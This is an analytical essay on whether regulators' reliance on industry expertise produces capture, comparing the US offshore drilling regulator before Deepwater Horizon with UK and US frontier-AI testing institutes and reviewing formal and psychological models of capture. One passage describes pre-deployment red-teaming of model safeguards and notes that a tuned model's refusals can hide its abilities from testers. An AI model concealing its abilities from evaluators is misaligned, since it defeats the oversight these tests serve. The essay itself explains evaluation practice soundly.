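# Regulators' dependence on industry expertise in offshore oil and in frontier AI

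## The oil regulator, the AI institutes and what each takes from industry

Officials often oversee industries whose engineers know far more than they do. A regulator needs technical standards, trained people and facts about particular machines to write rules and judge whether companies have kept them, and the nearest source is usually the industry itself. This dependence may lead regulators to favour the industry even when no company lobbies or bribes anyone. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because industries with good engineers also tend to have good lobbyists, and the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

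The US Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling from 1982 until 2010, when the government abolished it after the largest oil spill in US waters. It relied on the oil companies and their trade association for standards, recruits and technical judgement. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The institutes get access to these models, and some of their most experienced staff, from the developers, the companies that train the models. Because the institutes are only about three years old, there is much less evidence about them than about the MMS, which can be studied through inquiries, personnel records and a disaster.

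### Capture, lobbying and expertise asymmetry

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. Scholars dispute whether the industry has to intend this. Lobbying is a narrower term for an interested party's attempt to persuade officials or legislators to decide in its favour. Expertise asymmetry is a lasting gap in technical knowledge between an industry and the body that oversees it. Such a gap can exist without anyone acting to create it, and it does not necessarily mean that the regulator has been captured.

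The same people may both supply knowledge and lobby. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, writes the industry's technical standards and also lobbies for it in Washington. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the presidential inquiry into the 2010 spill said this lobbying compromised the API's role as a "reliable standard-setter".

### The Minerals Management Service

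Concerns about lost oil and gas revenue led to the creation of the MMS. In 1981 congressional committees heard that companies were underreporting the oil and gas they took from federal and Indian lands, that thieves were stealing oil from the fields, and that the government was failing to collect royalties. Interior Secretary James Watt appointed a commission, which recommended a single agency for leasing. Watt created the MMS by order on 19 January 1982, two days before the commission's report came out, and gave it work that the Geological Survey and the Bureau of Land Management had shared. Hogue (2010) recounts this history in *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service*, a study for Congress, and notes that the agency still rested on a secretary's order almost 30 years later. Congress funded it but never passed a law defining its duties.

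By the spring of 2010 the agency had about 1,719 employees and a budget of roughly $348 million. One division leased tracts of the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal control, and regulated the safety of drilling there. The shelf then supplied about a quarter of US oil production. The other division collected the revenue from federal and Indian mineral leases on land and at sea, which averaged more than $13 billion a year. After the spill Interior Secretary Ken Salazar called energy development, enforcement and revenue collection "conflicting missions". Hogue distinguishes this conflict of mission from the conflicts of interest of individual employees. Investigators had caught some employees in ethical lapses before the spill. But an agency with a duty to develop oil fields and collect the proceeds has a reason to favour drilling, regardless of how much its engineers know.

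Safety work consisted mainly of rules, permits and inspections. The rules were mostly prescriptive, specifying equipment and procedures, and the agency checked whether companies complied. A company needed a permit to drill a well and further approval to modify it. Engineers in district offices reviewed the applications, and because rigs work around the clock, a senior engineer in each Gulf district stayed on call after hours. The workforce did not grow in proportion to applications to modify, which rose in the New Orleans district from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, according to the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), an internal review.

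Inspectors visited the platforms and rigs. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, reports that the Gulf of Mexico, where most of the drilling took place, had about one inspector for every 54 facilities, while the Pacific region had about one for every five. It also notes that prescriptive rules take years to write and so lag behind new technology. The agency's funding and technical staffing stayed level or fell while the industry moved into deeper water.

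### The Deepwater Horizon blowout

An oil well is a hole drilled into rock that holds oil and gas under pressure. The crew lines the hole with steel pipe and pumps cement around the pipe to seal it. During drilling, a heavy fluid called mud fills the hole, and its weight holds the oil and gas down. A blowout happens when the pressure from below overcomes these barriers and oil and gas escape uncontrolled. As a last resort, the crew can shut the well by closing the blowout preventer, an assembly of very large valves on top of it.

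In April 2010 the rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo for BP, 49 miles off Louisiana. The water was about 5,000 feet deep, and the reservoir lay more than 13,000 feet below the sea floor. The crew was preparing to seal the well and leave it for later production. On 20 April the cement at the bottom of the well failed to hold back the oil and gas, the drilling mud was no longer heavy enough to do so, and the blowout preventer did not stop the flow. The explosion that followed killed 11 people. The rig sank, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil ran into the Gulf.

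The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama appointed, traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton. It also found that federal oversight was weak and said the regulator needed more technical expertise. A spill under weak oversight is not in itself evidence that industry had improperly influenced the regulator, because even a well-informed and wholly independent agency might have missed the companies' mistakes.

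Some of the testimony does concern expertise. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reports that senior Interior officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took over the effort to contain the spill. Both said they would hire a major oil company. Their answers illustrate the gap in expertise between the regulator and the industry, but the evidence is limited because it comes from only two inspectors, and closing a well under a mile of water takes ships and underwater equipment as well as knowledge.

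Within a month of the blowout, Salazar ordered the MMS split up, and on 18 June 2010 he abolished it. Its functions went to a temporary bureau, and by the end of 2011 leasing, safety enforcement and revenue collection each had its own agency.

### The AI institutes

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models and studies safeguards to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has more than 100 technical staff. On its recruitment page, AISI advertises "priority access to top models" and colleagues who include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

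Its US counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered that the term "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

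The centre's mandate, published as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. The mandate also directs it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments. The centre also has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

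Both institutes are best known for pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its release. The developer gives the testers a version of the model, commonly through an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. The testers then set it tasks that stand in for dangerous work, such as breaking into a practice computer network or solving the problems that stop a novice in a biology laboratory. They often let the model act as an agent, running programs and taking many steps on its own. They also attack the safeguards, looking for requests that get a forbidden answer from a model trained to refuse. Finally, they compare the results with those of earlier models or of people, and report to the developer and sometimes to the public.

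How much such a test can reveal depends on the access the developer gives. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site from around the time of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, warns that thorough evaluation may need more access than companies volunteer. It distinguishes black-box access, which shows testers only what goes in and what comes out, from white-box access, which also lets them examine the model's internal workings. It also distinguishes access to the model before the tuning that shapes its behaviour from access afterwards. A tuned model may refuse a task it could perform, which can hide the ability from testers. Even with full access, a poor score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers have not found how to bring it out.

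### The two cases side by side

The table compares what the MMS took from oil companies with what AISI and CAISSI take from developers.

| | Offshore oil: the MMS, to 2010 | Frontier AI: AISI and CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Regulations drew heavily on standards that the API had written | Few settled standards exist; CAISSI helps industry to write voluntary ones, and some test methods come from developers |
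| Staff | The agency recruited inspectors with experience in oil and gas companies | AISI employs senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and competes with developers for talent |
| Access to facts | Companies supplied well plans and test results; inspectors could also board a rig and look | Developers supply the model, mostly by voluntary agreement, and largely decide how much of it testers see |

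Despite these similarities, the MMS and the AI institutes have very different legal powers. The MMS could write binding rules, refuse permits, send inspectors aboard, levy penalties and suspend operations. A company that quarrelled with it still needed its approval to drill. AISI and CAISI mainly test models and have no power to compel developers. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Lutnick said of AI models in 2025, "we're not going to regulate it". Because the institutes work by agreement, they can lose access to a model, whereas the MMS never had to worry about losing access to a platform. The European Union's AI Office is more like the MMS, since the EU's AI Act lets it request information from developers and impose sanctions. But legal power does not give a regulator knowledge. Even with its powers, the MMS had rules that let companies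 take critical steps at Macondo without its review.

Offshore drilling is also a more mature technology than frontier AI. By 2010 engineers had been drilling offshore for decades, and they knew what a cement seal or a blowout preventer had to do, even if deep water strained the equipment. An official who lacked this knowledge could in principle learn it from someone who had it. AI testers have many questions that nobody can yet answer. Developers themselves struggle to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, and evaluation methods are still being drafted. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on how to evaluate "uplift", roughly the extra capability a person gains from a model's help. Hiring from developers can therefore narrow the institutes' gap in knowledge, but it cannot supply answers that the developers do not have.

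### What would count as evidence

To show that missing expertise alone, without lobbying, shifted oversight, a researcher would have to compare the regulator's decision with the one that officials with the same powers, budget and political superiors would have made had they known more. A lenient decision is not enough evidence, because the company may have been right and an expert regulator might have agreed with it.

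To count as capture, a regulator's errors must also mostly favour industry. An official who cannot judge a design may approve it anyway or refuse it out of caution, and errors in both directions are incompetence rather than capture. Something else must make the errors favour industry, such as a habit of accepting the company's figures whenever the agency has none of its own.

The MMS faced an active lobby, had ethical lapses and a stake in revenue, and employed too few staff, so nearly all the rival explanations could apply to it at once. Comparing inspectors per facility in the Gulf and the Pacific doesn't settle the question, because that ratio measures workload rather than expertise, and a Gulf engineer who approved a change after a quick look may have known what to ask but had no time to ask it.

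The most telling evidence would come from cases where officials' knowledge changed and little else did. An agency might acquire its own experts while its law and leadership stayed the same, or an experimenter might give two groups of officials the same file but only one group an independent analysis. If the better-informed officials made stricter decisions although industry pressure had not eased, their knowledge would be the likely reason. If their decisions stayed the same, something other than a lack of knowledge would probably be the cause. At the AI institutes, testers might soften a finding because they lack the expertise to check the developer's explanation, or because they fear losing access to the next model. More training would not help in the second case, since those testers may already understand the problem.

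## Formal models of a regulator that knows less than the industry

Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of dependence with formal models. The modeller states who knows what and what each side wants, assumes that everyone acts rationally, and works out the result. Such a model can show whether an honest official who faces no bribes or pressure could still end up with rules that suit the industry, and under what conditions. It cannot show what happened at the MMS or what happens at an AI institute.

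Suppose a regulator has to decide how long a rig may go between tests of its blowout preventer. The possible rules lie on a scale from 0, the strictest, to 1, the laxest, and x is the laxest rule that is still safe. The firm's engineers know x. The regulator knows only that x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It wants the rule to equal x, since a laxer rule is dangerous and a stricter one wastes money. The firm pays for every test but would bear only part of the damage from a spill, so it wants x + 0.1, where 0.1 is the firm's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the rule it wanted, so a distance of 0.2 means a loss of 0.04.

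A regulator with no information does best to set the rule at 0.5. Its average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

### Asking the firm for advice

If the regulator asked the firm for x and believed the answer, the firm would say x + 0.1 and get the rule it wanted. A regulator that expected this would subtract 0.1, but then the firm would add 0.2, and so on, so no exact figure from the firm is credible.

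Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much the firm can still credibly tell the regulator. In their model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects both. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. Their proof contained errors, but the theorem is correct, and Kono and Kandori (2021) gave a sound proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

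In the example the firm can send only two credible messages, "x is below 0.3" and "x is above 0.3". The regulator responds with a rule in the middle of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When x is exactly 0.3, the firm wants 0.4, which is equally far from both rules. When x is lower it prefers the stricter rule, and when x is higher it prefers the laxer one, so it has no reason to lie. A split at 0.5 would fail because the rules would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a firm that knew x to be 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would claim that x was above 0.5. Three messages would also fail, because the firm is honest only if each interval is wider than the one below it by 0.4, which is four times the firm's bias, and three such intervals do not fit on a scale of length 1.

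The regulator's average loss is about 0.031 when it listens in this way, much less than when it guesses. It learns more when the firm admits that the rule must be strict, which narrows x to a range of width 0.3, than when the firm says that a lax rule is safe, which narrows x only to a range of width 0.7.

A regulator that listens to the firm but makes the decision itself sets less precise rules, but they do not lean towards the industry on average. The regulator knows what the firm wants and discounts its claims accordingly, so the rules are too strict as often as they are too lax, and the average rule is 0.5, the same as the average x. The rules lean towards the industry only if the regulator fails to discount the firm's claims or lets the firm decide. Officials may fail to discount them because they share the industry's outlook, as the legal scholar James Kwak argues, or because technical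 material overwhelms them, as Wendy Wagner argues.

### Letting the firm write the rule

Delegation means letting the better-informed party decide. In the example, the firm would set the rule at x + 0.1, making every rule 0.1 too lax. The regulator would lose 0.01 on each decision, about a third of what it loses by listening to the firm and then deciding itself, so an honest regulator prefers to delegate. The industry then gets exactly the rules it wants without lobbying, even though the regulator has served the public as well as it could with what it knew.

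Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a decision-maker does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe the choice as one between losing information, because the adviser slants it, and losing control by delegating.

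The table gives the regulator's average loss in the example for firms with different biases. Guessing costs 0.083 whatever the bias.

| Firm's bias | Credible messages | Loss from listening | Loss from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Crawford and Sobel proved as a general result that advice becomes more informative as the two sides' interests come closer. As that happens, the regulator's loss from delegating the decision to the firm falls even faster than its loss from relying on the firm's advice. In this example, delegating beats listening whenever the advice carries any information, which requires a bias below 0.25. From 0.25 to about 0.289 the advice is worthless, but the regulator still does better by letting the firm decide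 than by guessing.

A gullible regulator who takes the firm's number at face value also ends up with x + 0.1. It loses 0.01, less than the sceptical regulator who listens to the firm but discounts its number. Someone who saw only the finished rules could not tell whether the regulator was gullible or had calculated the losses and chosen to delegate.

Delegation works only if the regulator leaves the firm's choice alone. If the firm expects officials to revise its proposal, it will again shape the proposal to influence them, and its information will be lost as before. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The MMS had a veto over drilling permits, and it came closer to full delegation when it adopted API standards as regulations. A limit fixed in advance does less harm than a veto because it does not depend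 on what the firm proposes. If the regulator in the example lets the firm choose any rule up to 0.9, its average loss falls from 0.01 to about 0.0087, and the regulator can set that limit without knowing x.

Delegation also weakens the case for hiring experts. Suppose the regulator could hire a staff able to find x exactly. The staff would be worth up to 0.083 per decision to a regulator that could otherwise only guess, and up to 0.031 to one that could otherwise only listen to the industry. A regulator that delegates loses only 0.01 per decision, so the staff is worth at most that much to it. If the staff costs more, the regulator is better off without it and will keep delegating because it has no experts. This could explain why a gap in expertise lasts even when the industry is not trying to keep the regulator ignorant.

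But these calculations treat a rule that is too lax as no worse than one that is too strict, which is a poor description of deepwater drilling. If an error on the lax side does more than about 23 times as much harm as an equal error on the strict side, the regulator in the example should stop delegating and guess instead, choosing a very strict rule of about 0.17. Expertise would then be worth about 0.23 per decision. So delegating to a slightly biased industry may be a reasonable choice for routine matters and a bad one for disasters.

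### McCarty's model of a complex industry

The political scientist Nolan McCarty applied these ideas to regulation and added a legislature. His *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013) starts from the debate that followed the 2007 financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks and restrict what they could sell, while opponents wanted to leave the structure of finance alone. The Dodd-Frank Act largely took a middle position, keeping the structure but giving agencies more powers and capacity to watch for risk. That position relies on agencies being able to learn enough about what the banks do.

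*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty 2017) develops the model further, with three players: a legislature, an agency and a firm, which may stand for a whole industry. The legislature decides whether to give the agency power to regulate the firm. The subject is complex in the sense that the firm holds most of the knowledge of what different policies would do. The firm can invest in regulating itself, and the agency, which has no independent source of expertise, can learn about the subject only by monitoring those efforts.

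The main result of McCarty's model is that outcomes move closer to what the firm prefers as policy becomes more complex. The worked example is much simpler, but it gives a sense of why. Suppose x could lie anywhere on a scale of length 2 instead of 1, because the technology is newer and officials are less sure what is safe. The expected loss from guessing quadruples, and the regulator will now accept a bias of up to about 0.577 rather than guess. It accepts laxer rules because its alternatives have got worse, even if the firm's interests haven't changed.

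An agency's capacity, its ability to find things out for itself, has the opposite effect. In the original example, suppose the regulator can discover x through its own study, at a cost equivalent to 0.04. It will delegate to a firm with a bias of up to 0.2, because a bias of 0.2 causes an equal loss, and will do the study if the bias is larger. If the cost of the study falls to 0.01, the regulator will tolerate a bias of only 0.1. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the book that contains McCarty's chapter, reports that firms in the chapter's model earn "expertise rents", advantages they owe to knowing more than the agency.

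McCarty's 2017 article shows why appointing a tougher agency can fail to solve the problem. When the agency's preferences differ from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. For example, an oil company that studies how its cement seals fail gives the agency the means to write a stricter rule about cement. If the company expects that rule, it may prefer not to do the study, which leaves the agency with less to learn from. Wallach notes that such considerations can lead the legislature in McCarty's chapter to prefer an agency sympathetic to the firms it regulates.

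The same incentive could affect AI developers, who run many of the tests that government testers learn from. A developer would have less reason to look for dangerous abilities if it expected its findings to become the basis for binding limits. The UK and US institutes cannot impose limits, so the threat of limits is weaker than it was under the MMS. This may be one benefit of the institutes' lack of power, but it would shrink if a government started to act on their results.

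Wallach doubts two assumptions in McCarty's chapter and thinks they drive its results. The first is that an agency can accurately learn a regulation's effects if it spends enough, and the second is that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. In frontier AI, spending more cannot get an agency an answer that nobody has found yet. Macondo is a strong reason to doubt the second assumption, since BP, Transocean and Halliburton all made mistakes about a well they were working on every day. If firms are often wrong, an agency that defers to them takes on their mistakes as well as their bias, so deference does more harm than the model implies.

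In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's editors, Moss and Carpenter, draw a different lesson from the chapter. They stress that policy in a complex field may seem to favour industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest, because regulators need information that only business has. The result may even be the best one available if the alternatives are banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. They conclude that an advantage to industry is not enough on its own to show capture, and that researchers must also examine how the industry's attempts at influence led to the decision.

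This defence is weaker for pure delegation than for the monitoring McCarty describes. In the worked example, delegation is far better for the regulator than a complete ban (a rule of 0), which would give a loss of 0.333, but it is no better than having no rule, because a single firm left alone would also choose x + 0.1. Delegation helps only if the rule binds a company that would otherwise have done worse, such as a careless one that ignores the practices of its more careful competitors.

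Moss and Carpenter also warn against treating complexity as a problem that regulators cannot overcome. They point to the regulation of medicines in the United States, where regulation itself produces enough information to outweigh the difficulty. A company there must run trials and submit the results before it can sell a new drug, which gives it a commercial reason to produce evidence. The MMS had a comparable power over drilling permits, but the UK and US AI institutes have no such power over the release of models.

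### Influence that also brings information

In the models so far, officials' own preferences stay fixed. Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, defines capture as the industry changing those preferences through costly effort. Some kinds of effort only win officials over, while others also produce information that makes policy less uncertain and regulation better. Hospitality might be an example of the first kind, and a detailed engineering briefing of the second.

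If officials were immune to all influence, the industry would gain less from producing information and would produce less of it. So Tai finds that the political leader who chooses the official generally does better with someone who is open to the kinds of influence that bring information, and who starts out more opposed to the industry than the leader is, than with someone who shares the leader's views and cannot be moved. In the worked example, the leader might appoint an official who initially wants x − 0.1. The industry's briefings move the official by 0.1 and reveal more about x. The official has then been captured by Tai's definition, but the public benefits because the final rule is close to x.

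Tai illustrates the argument by comparing two rulemakings at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Two cases can show that the mechanism is coherent, but not how common it is. The advice is also hard to follow, because the leader has to predict how far the industry will move the official, and a wrong prediction leaves the rules too strict or too lax. Schnakenberg and Turner (2016), whose model ProMarket discusses, give a similar warning about limits on influence. In their model, attempts to eliminate capture by restricting influence made policy less informed.

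Tai and McCarty give a legislature nearly opposite advice about whom to put in charge. In McCarty's model, a hostile agency discourages the firm from learning, because the agency will use the knowledge against it. In Tai's model, an official who starts out hostile encourages the firm to supply knowledge, because doing so can change the official's mind. They disagree because McCarty assumes that information from industry changes only what officials know, while Tai assumes it can change what they want. Since these are assumptions, the models can't settle which is right.

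### Rival firms and other advisers

The worked example has one firm, but the Gulf of Mexico had many operators and frontier AI has several developers. Rivals can help the regulator if their interests differ. Suppose two firms know x, one with a bias of 0.1 and the other with a bias of 0.02, and the regulator commits to adopting the stricter of their two proposals. The rule will be x + 0.02, and the regulator's loss will fall from 0.01 to 0.0004. The less biased firm might be one that already meets a high standard and wants its competitors to have to pay to meet it too.

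If both firms have a bias of 0.1, the regulator gains nothing from the second one. Either firm could propose x, but it loses nothing by proposing x + 0.1 and gains if the other does the same. A trade association makes this easier still by letting the firms agree on a single proposal. The number of firms is therefore a poor guide to how well a regulator can check what they tell it. A rival can also want rules stricter than safety requires if they would keep a competitor out, and a regulator committed to the stricter proposal would then have to adopt them.

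An intermediary may also help. Dessein identified cases in which the decision-maker does best to delegate to an intermediary, who consults the expert and then decides. In the worked example, this does not help with a bias of 0.1, because the loss from delegating directly to the expert is already small. With a bias of 0.25, the loss from direct delegation is 0.0625, and an intermediary whose preferences lie halfway between the two sides reduces it to about 0.052. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official through a senior one. It concludes that if the senior's bias is opposite to the junior's, the senior's filtering can make the messages more informative, and the minister may then do better to listen and keep the decision than to delegate it.

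Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using intermediaries in AI. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers, and developers who opted in would gain protection from some lawsuits over the misuse of their models. The theory of intermediaries supports this plan only if the private bodies' preferences lie between the government's and the developers'. Ball wants several bodies to compete, partly on cost and technical standards, but a body that depends on developers for business may come to share their preferences. The proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom".

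### Repeated dealings and penalties for lying

Regulators and companies usually deal with each other for years. If the regulator eventually learns what x was, it can stop trusting a firm that misled it, so the firm may give up a small gain now to remain credible later. This works only if the regulator discovers the errors. A rule for blowout preventers that is slightly too lax may cause no accident for decades, and by then the people who argued for it may have left. New AI models come out often, so testers may find out within months that a developer understated what a model could do. But a developer that supplies access voluntarily can punish the testers by refusing them access to the next model.

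Long relationships can bias decisions even when officials have all the knowledge they need. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models public-spirited officials who dislike criticism, and so make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of public view. If a company complains loudly about a strict decision while the public never hears about a lax one, a well-informed official may choose the lax one.

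The law can also penalize lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, sets out how theorists distinguish evidence from mere talk. Suppose that the firm in the worked example can stay silent but cannot fake its test results. If x is 1, the firm will prove it to get the laxest rule. The regulator will therefore assume that a silent firm has a lower x. This gives a firm with an x of 0.9 a reason to prove its figure too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower value of x. As a result, every firm discloses, the regulator sets the rule at x, and the firm gains nothing from its bias.

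The argument fails if the firm may truthfully say that it has no evidence. A developer that never tested whether its model could help with a cyberattack has no result to disclose, and the duty to disclose a bad result gives it a reason not to run the test. Small penalties for misreporting may not help much either. Kartik's earlier paper, *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003), combines messages that carry no penalty for lying with a second kind that does. As that penalty shrinks toward zero, the model comes arbitrarily close to Crawford and Sobel's, in which lying is never penalized.

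### What the firm knows and what the regulator knows about the firm

Dessein's case for delegation assumes that the regulator knows how biased the firm is. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, let the bias be uncertain and found that keeping control and asking for advice can be better. The worked example shows one reason. A firm whose bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.45 has an average bias of 0.225, which looks acceptable. But losses grow with the square of the error, so delegating to this firm produces an average loss of about 0.101, which is more than the loss from guessing. This is a serious problem for a regulator that has delegated for a long time. If drilling moves into deeper water and precautions become more expensive, the companies' bias may grow, and officials without expertise of their own may not notice.

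Firms also choose what to find out. Deimen and Szalay (2017) model an expert who chooses how much to learn about which action is best for himself and which is best for the decision-maker. If the decision-maker delegates the choice to him, he learns only which action is best for himself. If he only gives advice, he knows that the decision-maker will discount self-serving advice, and under some conditions this leads him to gather information equally useful to both. Under those conditions, asking for advice is better than delegating. So engineers on an industry committee that writes the standards may study how to save money on a test, but they might study how often the equipment fails if they had to persuade a sceptical official.

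Experts may also know less than the models assume. *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert* (Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty, 2014) shows that delegating to an expert who is still uncertain can be the wrong choice. Even when the two sides want almost the same thing, there is no general answer to whether the decision-maker should delegate.

This affects how accurate an independent expert has to be. Moss and Carpenter list cultivating diverse and independent experts among the remedies for capture, citing McCarty's chapter. In the worked example the firm knows x perfectly and overstates it by 0.1, so an independent analyst improves on delegation only if the analyst's typical error is below 0.1. That would often have been a demanding standard offshore, where the companies had decades of experience. But if the firm's own estimate of x typically misses by 0.2 and the firm still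 overstates it by 0.1, the loss from delegation is 0.05, and an unbiased analyst with a typical error of up to about 0.22 would do at least as well. Outside testers of AI models can therefore be less accurate and still be worth consulting when developers understand their own models poorly.

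## Psychological and legal accounts, and the dispute over what counts as capture

In the formal models, the regulator knows what the firm wants and corrects for it. Real officials may correct too little, because they trust the firm's engineers more than the evidence warrants or lack the time to check what the engineers send them. Either problem would repeatedly tilt decisions towards the industry, even if no official wanted that.

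### Officials who trust the industry too much

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, tries to explain why US bank regulators mostly gave the banks what they wanted in the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis. In one case a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the lawsuit the bank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. This put Citibank's fees under the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business, and the bank won. The regulator had a respectable argument, since a bank that doesn't have to follow fifty states' fee rules may be able to lend more cheaply. Kwak thinks many officials sincerely believed such arguments, and he asks why they found them so convincing.

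Kwak's answer is cultural capture, in which shared background, status and relationships influence regulators in place of material reward. Shared background matters because people favour their own group, even when the grouping is meaningless. In experiments, strangers sorted into groups at random or by a trivial trait gave more money to members of their own group and trusted them more. Trainee officers in the Swiss army did the same for their own platoons. A regulator who thinks of bankers as colleagues will probably trust their figures more readily too. Kwak describes a visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff of a new consumer protection agency. An employee of the bank's existing regulator, who was also in the room, said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had mistaken them for one of the visitors.

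People also defer to status, even when it is irrelevant to the matter at hand. In one experiment, players offered a larger share of some money to fellow players whom the experimenters had named "stars" after a trivia quiz. Bank regulators faced a harder version of this problem when deciding whether banks could use statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. Everyone knew the old rules were crude, and famous economists supported the new models. Officials who could not follow the mathematics could rely on little except reputation. Kwak grants that academic endorsement may be a fair guide to whether a theory is right, so some of this deference was reasonable.

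Relationships matter because people care what others think of them, especially people they will meet again. Researchers found that a supermarket cashier's speed depended on the speed of the cashiers who could watch her from behind, but not if they seldom shared a shift. Similarly, an official with no interest in an industry job may still find it awkward to refuse someone she sees every week. Kwak's examples include MMS inspectors who had grown up with the oil workers they inspected.

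The direction of this psychological bias depends on whom officials meet and admire, so it need not favour industry. Kwak notes that people who join the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often already have strong views about protecting the environment. In finance, industry had far more contact with officials than consumer groups did. The head of one US financial regulator said in 2011 that more than 90 per cent of its 475 meetings over five months had probably been with larger institutions or corporations.

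The experiments show that these tendencies exist, but most involved small sums and players with no duty to be impartial, so they do not show how far a trained official would yield when colleagues and courts may examine the decision. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. He also acknowledges that people have always had friends and groups, so these alone cannot explain why bank regulation loosened when it did. He suggests that their influence grew because finance became more complex and bankers' pay rose far above officials' pay. If he is right, cultural capture should be strongest where the questions are technical, the agency has few staff and the industry has high prestige. Frontier AI fits that description at least as well as offshore oil.

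Favourable conditions do not prove an effect, however. Jan Broulík, writing in ProMarket, looked for Kwak's conditions among US antitrust officials and found all of them. He traced the next jobs of 73 officials who left one enforcement bureau between 2014 and early 2020, and found that 52 went into private practice, where the main clients are the companies that such bureaus investigate. He concludes only that there is a risk. He also observes that US antitrust policy had recently become more vigorous without much support from private practitioners, so close ties did not prevent a stricter policy.

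### Officials with too much to read

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) describes how officials determined to resist the industry can still end up with rules that suit it, because it sends them more technical material than they can handle. She calls this information capture. The formal models posed the opposite difficulty, since the regulator could read any message without effort but had reason to doubt it.

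Her account rests on US administrative law. An agency that proposes a rule must invite comments and consider all of them, and the law does not limit their number, length or technicality. A company that may later challenge the rule in court has good reason to raise every objection in detail beforehand. The agency has good reason to make concessions on the technical ones, because a judge may strike down a rule that ignores them. Groups that represent the public run short of money and specialists, and many drop out. The agency then receives detailed objections and threats to sue mostly from industry.

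Wagner's main example is an EPA rule from the mid-1990s on toxic vapours from storage tanks at large petrochemical plants. Most tanks had to have tightly sealed lids, but seals wear out. The EPA told companies to have an employee look at the seal once a year, though it could have required continuous monitors or regular checks with a gas detector. A company that found a leak had 45 days to repair it and could give itself two extensions of 30 days each. Twenty-two companies and industry associations had commented on the tank rule, compared with two public interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. The 223-page final document, which also covered other equipment, dealt with more than 100 contested issues but did not explain why the inspections were so light.

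Wagner surmises that the public interest groups could not keep up, and that the EPA, close to a legal deadline, gave way on points where industry could claim to know better. Environmental groups can make this worse when they sue to enforce such a deadline, since conceding the industry's points is the quickest way to finish. Her reading is plausible, but she infers it from the result, and an agency that had read every page and thought worn seals a minor hazard might have written the same rule.

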